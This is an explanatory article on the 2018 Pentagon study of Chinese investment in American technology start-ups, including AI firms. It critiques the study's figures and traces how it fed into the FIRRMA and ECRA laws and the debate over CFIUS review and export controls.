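# The Pentagon's 2018 Report on Chinese Technology Investment and the Making of FIRRMA and ECRA

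## Investment review and export controls before 2018, and why the Pentagon ordered the study

*China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, is a study of Chinese investment in young American technology companies, including some working on artificial intelligence. They wrote it for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office the Pentagon set up to work with commercial technology firms. A draft circulated in Washington from early 2017, and the public version is dated January 2018. That August, President Trump signed two laws on many of the same issues. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) widened the government's power to review foreign investments, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave export controls on commercial technology a new statutory basis.

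Before FIRRMA and ECRA, the government had two main ways to keep sensitive technology from a foreign buyer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, could review foreign takeovers of American businesses. Export controls required a license for sending certain goods, software and technical information to foreigners. Brown and Singh complained that small investments in start-ups escaped both.

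### How a start-up raises money

Brown and Singh define a venture deal as a financing in which private investors, usually venture capital firms, provide equity capital to a start-up or growing company. The investors get shares in return. Most companies go through several rounds. In the seed round, investors fund an unproven idea. Later rounds are lettered Series A, Series B and so on, and tend to be larger. Among the deals with Chinese investors that Brown and Singh examined, the median round was $1.4 million at the seed stage, $8 million at Series A and $45 million at Series E or beyond. A new investor in a round usually ends up with a minority of the shares.

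Venture firms mostly invest money raised from limited partners, such as pension funds, universities, companies and wealthy families, who leave the choice of start-ups to the firm. A limited partner ordinarily sees the fund's returns but learns very little about the start-ups' technology. Someone who buys shares directly in a start-up has a much closer relationship with the company and may negotiate for a board seat or regular technical briefings.

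Brown (2018), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Monetary Policy and Trade*, told a House panel that he did not object to Chinese limited partners who stayed passive. He worried about direct investment because it could give investors access to a company's intellectual property, its know-how (the practical skill of making a technology work) and engineers they might hire away. He added that venture investors look at many more companies than they fund, and estimated that Chinese investors, taken together, had probably seen "upwards of half" of recent US venture financings. He inferred this from how the business works and offered no count to support it.

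What an investor learns about a company depends on their contract, which outsiders rarely see. Neurala, an AI start-up in Boston, took a minority investment from Haiyin Capital, a Chinese fund backed by the state-run Everbright Group. Its chief executive, Max Versace, told Defense News in 2017 that Neurala had taken major precautions to keep its source code away from Chinese investors. Outsiders could not check this because start-ups had no duty to disclose the terms of such deals. Neurala had also shown its software to the Secretary of the Air Force by programming a drone from an electronics shop to follow her. Versace said she was enthusiastic, but no one followed up.

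The military could lose a supplier when a Chinese investor bought a stake in a start-up, even if no secret leaked. According to Brown, defense agencies tend to avoid a start-up once foreigners own a significant part of it.

### What CFIUS could review

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when Americans worried about what newly rich oil-exporting countries might buy. The committee was required to monitor foreign investment but could not block it. It met ten times in its first five years, according to *Modernizing CFIUS* (Tarbert 2020), a history by the Treasury official who oversaw the committee from 2017 to 2019.

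In 1988, Congress authorized the President to prohibit a foreign takeover that threatened national security, provided that other laws were inadequate to the threat. Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, had tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, which supplied technology for missile guidance. *The Foreign Risk Review Modernization Act* (Zimmerman, 2019) recounts that the government appeared to have no legal tool to prevent the purchase. President Reagan assigned the review of deals to CFIUS. CFIUS had no statutory basis until 2007, when Congress, angry that the committee had cleared a Dubai state company to take over operations at six American ports, wrote its membership and procedures into law.

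By 2016, a review began when the buyer and the American company sent CFIUS a voluntary notice. The committee had 30 days for a first review and could take 45 more for an investigation. If it was still not satisfied, the case went to the President, who had 15 days to decide. Clay Lowery, a former Treasury official, explained the test to senators at a September 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018). Officials asked whether the buyer posed a threat, whether the business for sale created a vulnerability, and what the consequences would be if the threat and the vulnerability were combined. They often allowed a deal on conditions, which the companies accepted in a "mitigation agreement".

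Filing was voluntary, but companies had good reason to do it. CFIUS could review a deal that had not been filed, and the President could order a buyer to sell a company it already owned. Outright prohibitions were rare, and Lowery counted four in thirty years. He said that most deals carried no security risk and that companies expecting a refusal generally withdrew first to protect their reputations.

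All of this applied only where a foreigner would gain "control" of a US business. The Treasury's regulations set no percentage threshold for control. They defined it as the power to decide important matters at the company, whether through a majority of the votes, a dominant minority stake, board seats or a contract. A 30 percent shareholder might therefore have control at one company but not at another. Applying the test took judgment, and lawyers could design deals to avoid meeting it. Tarbert reports that CFIUS learned of investments that raised familiar security worries but fell outside its jurisdiction, and that officials suspected some parties of structuring deals to fall just outside it. He had argued for the reform in Congress, and his account can't be checked against a public count because the committee keeps its cases confidential.

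The law had odder gaps too. It covered a foreigner who bought a business next to a military base but not one who bought bare land there. An American company could put its technology into a joint venture abroad without a review, because no US business changed hands. The number of cases that did qualify for review rose from fewer than 100 a year in 2009 and 2010 to nearly 240 in 2017, while the staff stayed roughly the same size. The share of cases that went to the longer investigation rose from about 4 percent in 2007 to about 70 percent in 2017.

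### What export controls covered

Two departments kept the lists used for export controls. The State Department kept the US Munitions List, which covered articles and services designed or adapted for military use. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), kept the Commerce Control List, made up mainly of "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Each entry on the Commerce list had a classification number and described the item's characteristics and capabilities, and exporters were responsible for comparing their products with the entries. Brown and Singh note that giving technical information to a foreign national also counted as an export, wherever the conversation took place.

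Commerce's half of the system, which covered dual-use technology, had an awkward legal basis. The department had issued its regulations under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress allowed to lapse in August 2001. Presidents then kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law meant for national emergencies, by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. In 2016, these routine controls still depended on the emergency declared in 2001.

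Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at Commerce from 2010 until January 2017, argued at the Senate Banking Committee hearing that the existing system could protect early-stage technology, but officials had not used it. CFIUS could act only when there was a transaction, he said, while export rules applied to technology transfers with or without one. He said the government should describe any technology that worried it and control it. It could quickly impose a temporary control alone and then bring in its allies, since a lasting control by one country tends to push the work abroad.

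Brown doubted that this would work for start-ups. He told the House panel that the lists mostly described products, so they lagged behind research. He was not aware of any critical technology, such as artificial intelligence or quantum computing, that was listed in its own right rather than through particular products containing it. Agreement with allies typically took two to three years, he said, and the technology might have matured by then. He was also skeptical that a small Silicon Valley company would know it had to consult the Commerce Department.

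Brown and Singh's views were closer to Wolf's than this suggests. Brown and Singh conceded that the legal authority for effective controls already existed, if Defense, State and Commerce could agree on what to protect, and they blamed a lack of foresight and political will. Wolf granted that a broad technology is "very hard" to describe, though he thought this difficulty was a useful check on controls that reach too far. The main problem, then, was that nobody had defined a field like artificial intelligence narrowly enough to exclude ordinary commercial software.

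### A small stake and a takeover

A hypothetical deal in 2016 shows how an investment could avoid both CFIUS review and export controls. A foreign fund buys 8 percent of a California start-up that makes image-recognition software and takes one of the five seats on its board. The founders and their American backers hold the other four, and the fund has no special rights. CFIUS has no jurisdiction, because one director in five cannot decide the company's important matters. Nobody has to notify the government, which may never hear of the deal. At board meetings, the fund's director learns which methods worked, which customers are testing the product and which engineers the company most needs to keep. If the software is not on an export control list, the founders can explain it to him without a license.

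Small changes to the facts would alter the result. A right to appoint the chief executive might have amounted to control. If the software had been on the Commerce list, the company might have needed a license before showing a foreign director the technical details.

CFIUS could review the attempted purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, because the buyer wanted the whole company, which left no doubt about control. The buyer, Canyon Bridge, was an investment vehicle that combined Chinese capital with American managers. President Trump blocked the purchase on September 13, 2017. Opening a Senate Banking Committee hearing the next morning, Senator Mike Crapo called it a "textbook" case. He said, relying partly on press reports, that Lattice held valuable intellectual property, that the US government used its products, and that the buyers had strong ties to the Chinese government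 and its space program. Brown and Singh suspected that the buyers had formed Canyon Bridge to obscure the source of the money and improve the odds of approval. If Canyon Bridge had instead sought 8 percent of Lattice and a board seat, CFIUS might have had no authority to review the deal.

### Carter's request and the two editions

The Pentagon had its own reasons to care about small stakes in start-ups. American military superiority since 1945 had depended on being first with new technology, such as nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs, and much of that technology came from government-funded research. Brown and Singh expected the next generation of such technology to come largely from young companies with big commercial markets. A rival that invested in those companies could learn about a technology as early as the US military did.

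DIUx existed to bring such companies into defense work. The Pentagon founded it in 2015, and by September 2018 it had completed 84 contracts, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's New Ambassador to Silicon Valley Is Hawkish on China* (2018). Its staff were therefore pursuing some of the same start-ups as the Chinese funds.

In the autumn of 2016 Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, and General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a study of whether and how China was acquiring technology through investments in early-stage firms. Brown gave this account to the House panel in April 2018 and again that July in *Statement before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Brown, 2018). Defense News, citing a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, also said that Carter commissioned the study. The government had no overall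 picture of these investments, because CFIUS saw only the deals that came before it and only private data companies tracked venture investment as a whole.

Brown had just left the top job at Symantec, a cybersecurity company, and came to DIUx through a White House fellowship for people from industry. Before Symantec, he had spent 20 years at the computer storage maker Quantum, which he also led. He had invested in start-ups and sat on their boards, so he knew from experience what directors get to see. Singh had worked on the staffs of the National Security Council and the National Economic Council at the White House, where his duties included managing economic relations with China and India, according to Brookings' *Pavneet Singh*.

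They finished a first version in February 2017, a month after Carter left office, and marked it "Pre-Decisional Draft 1.0". The Pentagon refused to release it, and Defense One reported in *This Pentagon Paper Explains Why the Trump Administration Is Reining In Tech* (reposted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America) that its Freedom of Information Act request was denied in June 2017. Even specialists were unsure whether the paper was classified. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that September that he could not see why the Pentagon had classified its report on the subject, but Brown has always described the study as unclassified. The draft became public anyway when the committee reprinted it in the hearing record.

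The public edition, dated January 2018, appeared on the DIUx website in March with no announcement. The phrase "2016 and 2017 Data" on its title page is slightly misleading, since the draft's figures already ran through 2016. Brown and Singh went back to their data supplier in October 2017, revised the figures for earlier years and added the first ten months of 2017, so the two editions have different numbers for the same years.

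## What the report counted and what it concluded

Brown and Singh took their figures from CB Insights, a private company that tracks start-up funding. They looked at venture financings of American companies between January 2010 and October 2017, from seed rounds to Series E and beyond, and picked out those with at least one investor from mainland China or Hong Kong. They found 537 such investors, including venture funds, internet companies, wealthy individuals, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds.

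These investors joined 1,201 funding rounds, which raised about $31 billion in total. American start-ups raised about $372 billion over the same period, so rounds with a Chinese investor accounted for 8 percent of that amount. The share rose from 1 percent in 2010 to a peak of 16 percent in 2015, then fell to 10 or 11 percent in 2016 and 2017.

Chinese investors took part in 81 deals with artificial intelligence companies, worth $1.3 billion, and 69 of those came in 2014 or later. They also took part in 100 deals in financial technology worth $3.5 billion, 40 in virtual and augmented reality worth $2.1 billion, and 34 in robotics worth $237 million.

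### What the 16 percent measures

All these dollar figures are deal value with Chinese participation, which is the full size of every funding round that included a Chinese investor. If a Chinese fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the total goes up by $100 million.

In 2015, Chinese investors joined 271 rounds worth a total of $11.5 billion, or 16 percent of the $72 billion market. But Brown and Singh also estimate, without explaining how, that Chinese investors themselves put in $3 to $4 billion that year, about 4 to 6 percent of the market. Their summary opens with the claim that Chinese participation had reached "10-16% of all venture deals", which a reader could easily mistake for a share of the number of deals or of the money supplied.

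The 2015 peak was also in value only. Chinese investors joined 273 rounds in 2016, two more than in 2015, but the average round fell from about $43 million to $23 million.

A pie chart in the appendix has the same problem. It shows China investing $24 billion in American start-ups from 2015 to 2017, more than any other foreign country. That figure is the sum of the three annual totals for whole funding rounds, so it includes money from American and other investors. China may still rank first among foreign countries if Brown and Singh counted the others in the same way.

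### Magic Leap, HAX and GGV

Some of the sectors are so small that one deal can distort their totals. In February 2016 Magic Leap, an augmented reality company in Florida, raised almost $800 million from a group that included the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The 17 virtual and augmented reality rounds with Chinese investors that year totaled $1.27 billion, and Magic Leap's round was more than three-fifths of that. Brown and Singh report that their four key sectors (AI, robotics, virtual reality and financial technology) grew from about 20 percent of Chinese investment in 2015 to 40 percent in 2016. Without Magic Leap, the 2016 figure would be about 31 percent.

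The report also misidentifies at least one firm as Chinese. It profiles HAX, which helps hardware start-ups build prototypes in Shenzhen, as a Chinese venture firm. *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018), a critique from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, points out that Europeans founded and ran HAX and that its money came from SOSV, a global venture firm.

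The mistake could substantially affect the robotics count. Brown and Singh write that HAX took part in 14 of the 29 deals involving Chinese investors between 2014 and 2016. They were almost certainly describing robotics alone, because their chart shows 731 such deals in those years, while the robotics chart shows exactly 29. If HAX was not Chinese, the robotics count for those years could fall by nearly half, depending on how many of the 14 deals had another Chinese investor.

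GGV Capital is a less certain case. Brown and Singh name it as an example of a Chinese venture firm, but *US tech giants funding China's race to supremacy in AI*, a news article reposted on a web forum, describes it as a global firm based in California that has invested heavily in Chinese AI companies. Brown and Singh did not publish their list of 537 investors, so readers cannot tell whether the totals include GGV's deals.

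### Other counts of Chinese investment

Rhodium Group (2019), a New York research firm, estimated how much of the money was Chinese. It divided each round equally among the investors, so one Chinese investor out of five counted for a fifth of the round. It counted only investors whose ultimate owner was in mainland China. By this estimate, Chinese investors supplied $2.8 billion in 2015, or about 4 percent of the $72 billion market that CB Insights recorded.

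This estimate is near the bottom of Brown and Singh's range, but the two may not be independent, since Brown and Singh list Rhodium among their sources of venture data. The equal split is also a rough assumption. Rhodium had earlier put the 2015 figure at $2.4 billion, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese investors focus on US tech startups* (2018).

The number of rounds differs in the other direction. *Chinese investment in U.S. startups peaks but 'tremendous uncertainty' ahead* (Somerville, 2019) reports that Rhodium found more than 300 rounds at the peak, compared with 271 in the CB Insights data for 2015. Rhodium had the narrower definition of a Chinese investor, so Brown and Singh probably missed some deals as well as including some they shouldn't have.

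Over the longer period from 2000 to 2018, Rhodium Group found that only about 2 percent of American companies that received venture money had Chinese investors. This figure understates how large the Chinese presence had become, because four-fifths of the rounds Chinese investors joined took place after 2013.

*From China to San Francisco* (Kagan, Gelles and Arnold 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focused on AI. It took 177 leading American AI start-ups from published rankings and looked up their investors in Crunchbase, another commercial database. Only 5 percent of the investors were in China or Hong Kong, but 20 percent of the companies had at least one such investor. Among all 3,029 AI start-ups in the database, 7 percent had such an investor.

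The data run to September 2020, and most of the investments date from 2017 or later, so they can't be used to check the earlier figures directly. The three companies with the most Chinese investors, Pony.ai, TuSimple and Kneron, had operations in both China and the United States, so "American start-up" is a slightly loose description of them.

| What was measured | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
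| Full value of rounds with a Chinese investor, 2015 | Brown and Singh | $11.5 billion, 16% of the market |
| Money from Chinese investors, 2015 | Brown and Singh | $3–4 billion, about 4–6% |
| Money from mainland Chinese investors, 2015 | Rhodium Group | $2.8 billion, about 4% |
| Venture-backed companies with a Chinese investor, 2000–2018 | Rhodium Group | about 2% |
| Leading AI start-ups with a Chinese investor, to 2020 | Kagan and colleagues | 20% |
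| Those start-ups' funding rounds with a Chinese investor | Kagan and colleagues | 8% of rounds, 15% of value |

### From investment to military risk

Brown and Singh argue that the line between commercial and military technology is blurring. Virtual reality for games is about as sophisticated as the kind in military simulators, and image recognition built for online shopping can help track terrorists. They also call AI and robotics "foundational" because many later products will depend on them, as electronics depend on semiconductors. A country that lost its lead in AI would also fall behind in the products built on it.

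Brown and Singh believe Chinese investors would use their early access to such technology to benefit China, because its government has published plans to lead in these fields and the Communist Party has enough control to make investment serve national goals. China's military could then have the new technology as soon as America's does.

The link between the investors and the Chinese state is the least certain part of the report's argument. MacroPolo objects that the link is an inference, with almost no evidence that the government directed venture investments or that the investments led to a transfer of technology. The report's main example of "government sponsorship" is Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing firm that had received official awards as a technology incubator. MacroPolo replies that such awards are very common in China and that Sinovation's American funds got their money mostly from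 American organizations. The MacroPolo author had worked with Sinovation's founder and discloses this in the critique.

Rhodium Group found that 89 percent of the rounds with Chinese participation had only private Chinese investors. Private ownership doesn't rule out state influence, and some state money reached Silicon Valley. According to a Foreign Policy article, Danhua Capital, a Palo Alto venture firm with Chinese government backing, had dozens of American start-ups in its portfolio. Brown and Singh write that one of Danhua's investors was a fund indirectly owned by 17 Chinese state enterprises. This gave the state a possible route to the start-ups' technology, but it doesn't show that anyone used it.

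The choice of sectors is weak evidence of whether Chinese investors were pursuing profit or strategy. Brown and Singh note that Chinese investors favored the same technologies as American ones. Investors looking only for profit would do that too. Kagan and colleagues found Chinese investors in 20 percent of leading AI companies, compared with 13 percent of leading start-ups in other industries, but could not tell whether the reason was money, strategy or both.

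Brown and Singh treat venture investment as a small part of a larger effort. They list eight other routes for technology transfer, including industrial espionage, cyber theft, universities and programs to recruit scientists, and argue that China gains more by combining them. But they concede that "there are not enough examples to definitively say there is a standard playbook".

The report's few examples are mixed. In one, hackers altered a company's sales figures so that it would be more willing to accept a Chinese offer. The only example with a named start-up is Quixey, a Silicon Valley search company that had Alibaba as both an investor and a major customer. Alibaba refused to pay for custom work, then used Quixey's shortage of cash to get better financing terms. The case shows the power an investor can have over a start-up, but it looks like a commercial dispute with no evident connection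 to the Chinese military.

Brown and Singh would probably answer much of the criticism of their figures by saying that access matters more than the sum invested, because a small stake with a board seat can reveal as much as a large one. Rhodium Group agrees that venture investors watch their companies closely and influence them through the directors they appoint. Its *Two-Way Street* (2019), a summary of the same research, adds that government screening had left Chinese venture capital "virtually untouched" before November 2018, so it could continue in semiconductors and other sensitive fields. FDD (2022), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, extends the argument to limited partners in American funds. Brown had not objected to these investors as long as they stayed passive.

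This is a reasonable defense of the worry about small stakes, but it weakens the case for the 16 percent figure. A $1 million seed round that puts a Chinese investor on the board barely affects the dollar total, while a Chinese investor with no special rights in Magic Leap would add almost $800 million. A better measure would be the number of start-ups that gave Chinese investors a board seat or technical information. None of these studies has that number, because the contracts are private.

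### Do Chinese graduates go home?

The list of routes also includes universities. Brown and Singh infer that Chinese citizens make up a quarter of graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at American universities. They claim that "nearly all will take their knowledge and skills back to China", because these graduates have no visas to remain.

This is wrong for people with doctorates. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) used a National Science Foundation survey and found that about 90 percent of the more than 55,000 Chinese citizens who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 still lived there in February 2017. The premise about visas was also mistaken, because foreign STEM graduates can work for up to three years on their student visas, and employers can then sponsor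 them for a work visa or permanent residence.

Other evidence supports this. Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?* reported that only about 10 percent of Chinese computer science PhD graduates planned to leave the United States in each year from 2005 to 2018. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked STEM PhD graduates of all nationalities, including Americans, through the addresses on their scientific papers. About 10 percent had left within five years and 25 percent within 15. China had been the most common destination since the mid-2000s, but the study gives no separate rate for Chinese graduates.

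Graduates who live abroad are less likely to answer the survey, so the true stay rate may be somewhat below 90 percent. The survey also leaves out people with only a master's degree, who may behave differently. But Brown and Singh calculated their "quarter" from figures for doctoral programs, so doctoral graduates are a fair test of their claim.

Immigration rules still make some difference. A research brief from the Cato Institute links each year of delay in getting a green card to a 2.4-percentage-point drop in the share of Chinese graduates who stay, relative to graduates from most other countries.

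### Why the existing tools fell short

Brown and Singh considered CFIUS a blunt tool for slowing technology transfer. They listed non-controlling investments, technology licenses and assets bought out of bankruptcy among the deals it could not review. They saw one advantage in the vague definition of control, since it let the committee review more deals than a fixed 51 percent threshold would.

Even when CFIUS had jurisdiction, it reviewed one deal at a time, so it could clear a series of purchases that together damaged a whole industry. Brown and Singh thought this was happening in semiconductors. The committee also had no formal way to score risk by country and sector, and Congress gave it no dedicated funding. Brown and Singh also criticized its practice of approving deals on conditions. They said that officials often wrote the agreements setting these conditions in a hurry, and that the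 government assigned nobody to monitor them, which "undoubtedly means they are unenforced". They give no examples of unenforced agreements.

Brown and Singh also saw practical obstacles to using export controls, even though the legal powers already existed. Exporters pressed officials to define controlled items as narrowly as possible, especially when foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. Controls on something as broad as AI would be very unpopular with technology companies, whose largest markets were for harmless commercial uses. Enforcement officers had no duty to seek out new start-ups or look into their relations with investors. Brown and Singh warned that if the United States acted alone, a technology might develop faster abroad, and foreign money could reach it through an allied country.

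### What the two editions recommended

The 2017 draft proposed that the Pentagon draw up a list of critical technologies and called for restrictions on Chinese investment in them, according to Reuters' *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017), which was based partly on a copy of the unreleased paper. The draft also proposed more counterintelligence work and changes to immigration policy so that Chinese graduate students could stay in the United States.

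The public edition is much looser, sorting possible measures into "defensive" and "proactive" policies. The defensive policies, which would slow the transfer of technology, are CFIUS reform, export controls, immigration policy for foreign students, and counterintelligence. The proactive policies, which would help the United States develop more of its own technology, are research funding, incentives for American students to study STEM subjects, and policies for economic growth. Brown and Singh are most definite about federal spending on research and development, which they say had fallen from a peak of 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.7 percent and must rise.

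The report leaves three of the hardest decisions to the government: how many technologies to protect, how closely to work with allies, and what to do about foreign STEM students. It no longer directly proposes a list of critical technologies, but says that agencies could coordinate their defenses if they first agreed on what to protect. The Pentagon had started a list in 2016, but it focused on technologies for current weapons programs, not on what start-ups were developing.

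The most striking change is on immigration. The draft favored letting Chinese graduates stay. The public edition lists immigration policy among the ways to deter technology transfer, and criticizes the State Department for not considering the risk to critical technologies when it issues student visas. An official could reasonably read that as advice to admit fewer Chinese students.

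## How the report reached Congress and what FIRRMA and ECRA took from it

In the autumn of 2016, around the time Carter and Selva asked for the Pentagon study, Senator John Cornyn of Texas asked his aide David Hanke to find gaps in what CFIUS could review and suggest legislation to close them. Hanke (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, recalled that Cornyn was alarmed by China's efforts to acquire American technology. Work on what became FIRRMA had therefore begun months before Brown and Singh finished their draft in February 2017.

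Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein of California, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and he said they also based the bill partly on what they regularly heard there. Hanke adds that the drafters held hundreds of meetings and calls with CFIUS officials, companies, investors and foreign governments. He says the executive branch was slow to support the idea at the end of the Obama administration and the start of Trump's.

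### From the leaked draft to the bill

The New York Times reported on the Pentagon draft in March and April 2017. ChinaFile's one-sentence notice of the April story, *China Tech Investment Flying under the Radar, Pentagon Warns*, summarizes the main message as a need for tougher controls on Chinese investment in start-ups with military applications. Reuters obtained a copy and described it on June 14, a day after Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told a Senate hearing that CFIUS was "outdated".

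By then Cornyn was drafting his bill. An aide told Reuters that the Pentagon would lead an effort to identify technologies for CFIUS to watch, with advice from the technology industry and the Commerce and Energy departments, and that the bill itself would not name particular technologies. The draft report had similarly proposed that the Pentagon draw up a list of critical technologies. This similarity is the best sign that Brown and Singh influenced an early version of the bill, although Cornyn's staff could have reached the same idea on their own.

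Cornyn and Feinstein introduced FIRRMA on November 8, 2017, and Representatives Robert Pittenger and Denny Heck sponsored the House version. The public edition of the Pentagon study, dated January 2018, cites the bill and notes its broad support in the administration, so only the earlier draft could have shaped the bill as introduced. Hanke later called the study "one of the analytical underpinnings" of FIRRMA, but he was describing the January edition. He also repeated the study's misleading figure of 10 to 16 percent of "all venture deals".

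Zimmerman attributes the law mainly to fear of China's growing economic and technological power. Members of Congress had already objected to Chinese bids for the technology company 3Leaf Systems, the pork producer Smithfield and the Swiss agriculture company Syngenta. Broadcom's bid for the chipmaker Qualcomm, which President Trump blocked in March 2018, added urgency. Broadcom was based in Singapore, but much of the debate was about competition with China in 5G wireless technology.

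These were all acquisitions, which CFIUS could already review. They help explain why Congress wanted a stronger committee, but not why the bill also covered small stakes in start-ups. Brown and Singh's study and the intelligence briefings are more likely to have influenced that part.

### How officials and senators used the study

The study received its clearest public credit at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on January 18, 2018. The chairman, Mike Crapo, said that it "is credited as being the catalyst for much of the impetus" behind the reform, but he did not say who credited it (Senate Banking Committee, *CFIUS Reform*, 2019).

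Two Democrats drew on the 2017 draft at the same hearing. Robert Menendez described the concerns it raised about Chinese money in AI, robotics and financial technology start-ups. Elizabeth Warren cited its recommendation that CFIUS rely less on mitigation agreements, which are hard to enforce, and asked how the government could monitor them. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, suggested that the companies put money in escrow to pay for the monitoring.

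James Mulvenon, a China specialist at the contractor SOS International, was the bill's strongest supporter among the witnesses. He told the senators that his organization had collaborated on the Pentagon study. Brown and Singh also repeatedly cite *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a book he co-wrote, so his testimony is not independent support for their findings.

In June 2018, the White House Office of Trade and Manufacturing Policy published *How China's Economic Aggression Threatens the Technologies and Intellectual Property*, which quoted the study at least seven times. The paper gave the Chinese share of venture deals as 7 to 10 percent, so it apparently still relied on the study's 2017 draft. Only three of the seven quotations were about investment, and the others were about espionage, Chinese students and China's collection of published research. FIRRMA had been before Congress for seven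 months by then, so the quotations are evidence of the study's standing in the White House but not of the bill's origins.

Brown's own appearances before House panels, in April and July 2018, also came after the bill's introduction.

### The fight over joint ventures

FIRRMA was meant to close two gaps. One was minority stakes in start-ups, the main subject of the Pentagon study. The other was joint ventures abroad, in which an American company shares technology and engineers with a foreign partner, usually in China. Hanke says Congress was especially worried about older kinds of semiconductors. The Commerce Department had stopped controlling them, but American companies still had valuable know-how in making them.

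Brown and Singh list joint ventures among the deals CFIUS could not review, but they barely analyze them. The bill's joint-venture clause, which drew the strongest opposition, was probably based more on Hanke's own research than on their paper.

Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice president who had once run export controls at Commerce, told the Senate Banking Committee that the clause would turn CFIUS into a regulator of outbound business. The clause covered contributions of technology and related support through "any" type of arrangement, which he said could include selling a server to a bank in Singapore or licensing a database to a drug company in Switzerland. The bill exempted ordinary customer relationships but left regulators to define them. Padilla expected the caseload to rise from about 250 a year to thousands or tens of thousands. He also expected that American companies would face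 restrictions that foreign competitors did not, and might move research abroad to avoid them.

Cornyn had spoken before the witnesses and tried to answer such objections in advance. He rejected the charge of overreach, saying that CFIUS was part of the national security apparatus and not a normal regulator. He said export controls would remain the "first line of defense", but they had limits and needed CFIUS behind them. The bill would exempt deals that other laws already handled adequately and deals with certain allied countries. He also promised to find the money to handle the caseload.

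This was a fair answer on resources, but it did not settle what counted as an ordinary sale. Hanke says the clause was narrow because it applied only when a company transferred both intellectual property and know-how related to a "critical technology". But the version the Senate later passed would have let CFIUS itself add to the list of critical technologies, so companies had some reason to doubt that the clause would stay narrow.

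Padilla and Mulvenon also disagreed about whether export controls could keep joint ventures from passing on controlled technology. Mulvenon described a company that removes the controlled 30 percent of a technology before sharing the rest with a Chinese partner. Its engineers still know the missing part and may help rebuild it while working on the venture's problems. Senator Chris Van Hollen pointed out that the law already required a license to share such knowledge. Mulvenon agreed, but said that inside a venture in China the government could rely on little except the good will of the people involved. CFIUS review would have let the government stop such a venture before the engineers started work, but it would also have required reviewing many harmless ones.

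### Venture capital, allies and the definition of AI

Minority stakes caused much less disagreement. Padilla, the bill's sharpest critic at the hearing, agreed that CFIUS should be able to examine an investment that gave the investor a board seat and access to information but not control.

Scott Kupor, of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, spoke for the National Venture Capital Association. He supported the bill's aims but wanted clear language establishing that having foreign limited partners did not make an American venture fund "foreign." He argued that venture capitalists who sat on a start-up's board had a duty to keep its secrets from such partners. He also asked for an exemption for very small direct investments.

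The final law largely met the first request. It exempts a foreign limited partner's investment through a fund if an American general partner runs the fund and the foreign partner neither controls the fund's decisions nor has access to sensitive technical information. Congress did not grant the second request, and the law sets no minimum size for a reviewable stake.

Kupor also raised a difficulty with screening start-ups. A young company's product changes many times, and its military uses may not be clear for three to five years. By then investors have already supplied much of its money. He admitted he had no good solution, and nobody else at the hearing offered one.

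Hufbauer wanted the law to name the adversaries and technologies that worried the government. He also wanted officials to consider whether allies sold the same technology, and to press those allies to block it too. Congress did not limit FIRRMA to named adversaries, and Zimmerman found only one small reporting requirement in the final text that mentions China. ECRA comes closer to Hufbauer's proposal on allies, because it requires the government to seek allied controls.

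Several witnesses wanted the government to be more specific about technology. Congress had created the Militarily Critical Technologies List to keep export controls current, but Padilla said the Pentagon had not updated it since 2011. He did not expect a vague new list to do better. For example, he said the concern "cannot just be we are worried about AI" and that officials would have to specify a parameter or an algorithm.

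In testimony to a House committee a month earlier, Segal (2017) had urged a narrow focus on technologies that threatened the American military edge. He acknowledged that this was hard for AI because it has both civilian and military uses.

### The bargain in Congress

The joint-venture clause did not survive. Hanke says that companies with large operations in China opposed it so aggressively that its sponsors had to drop it. With help from the executive branch, they replaced it with a new process for putting export controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". "Foundational" mainly meant mature technologies like the older semiconductors, and "emerging" meant the kind that start-ups were developing. (Brown and Singh had used "foundational" differently, for new fields such as AI.)

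The Senate passed FIRRMA on June 18, 2018, as part of the annual defense bill. Its version still let CFIUS decide for itself which additional technologies were "essential to national security", and so which minority investments it could review. In conference, House negotiators insisted on removing that power, and the two sides moved the new export control process from FIRRMA to ECRA, where it became Section 1758. Export controls would now determine which technology investments CFIUS could review.

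Hanke, who helped draft the bill and plainly regrets the change, blames a late burst of lobbying by companies that wanted to share more technology with China, but he names none of them. Their side also had a reasonable argument, because CFIUS works in secret and a start-up would have found it harder to know whether it needed to file if the committee could widen its own jurisdiction. Padilla had told the senators in January that a regulator should define what it regulates instead of asking companies to "bring us everything", and Kupor had asked for clear rules for the same reason.

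The negotiators' choice also moved the law away from the Pentagon draft. Brown and Singh had wanted the Pentagon to draw up the list, and Cornyn's early plan had the Pentagon leading the work. But the Senate then gave the decision to CFIUS, and the final law put Commerce in charge. Hanke says Commerce had generally been much less concerned about technology going to China.

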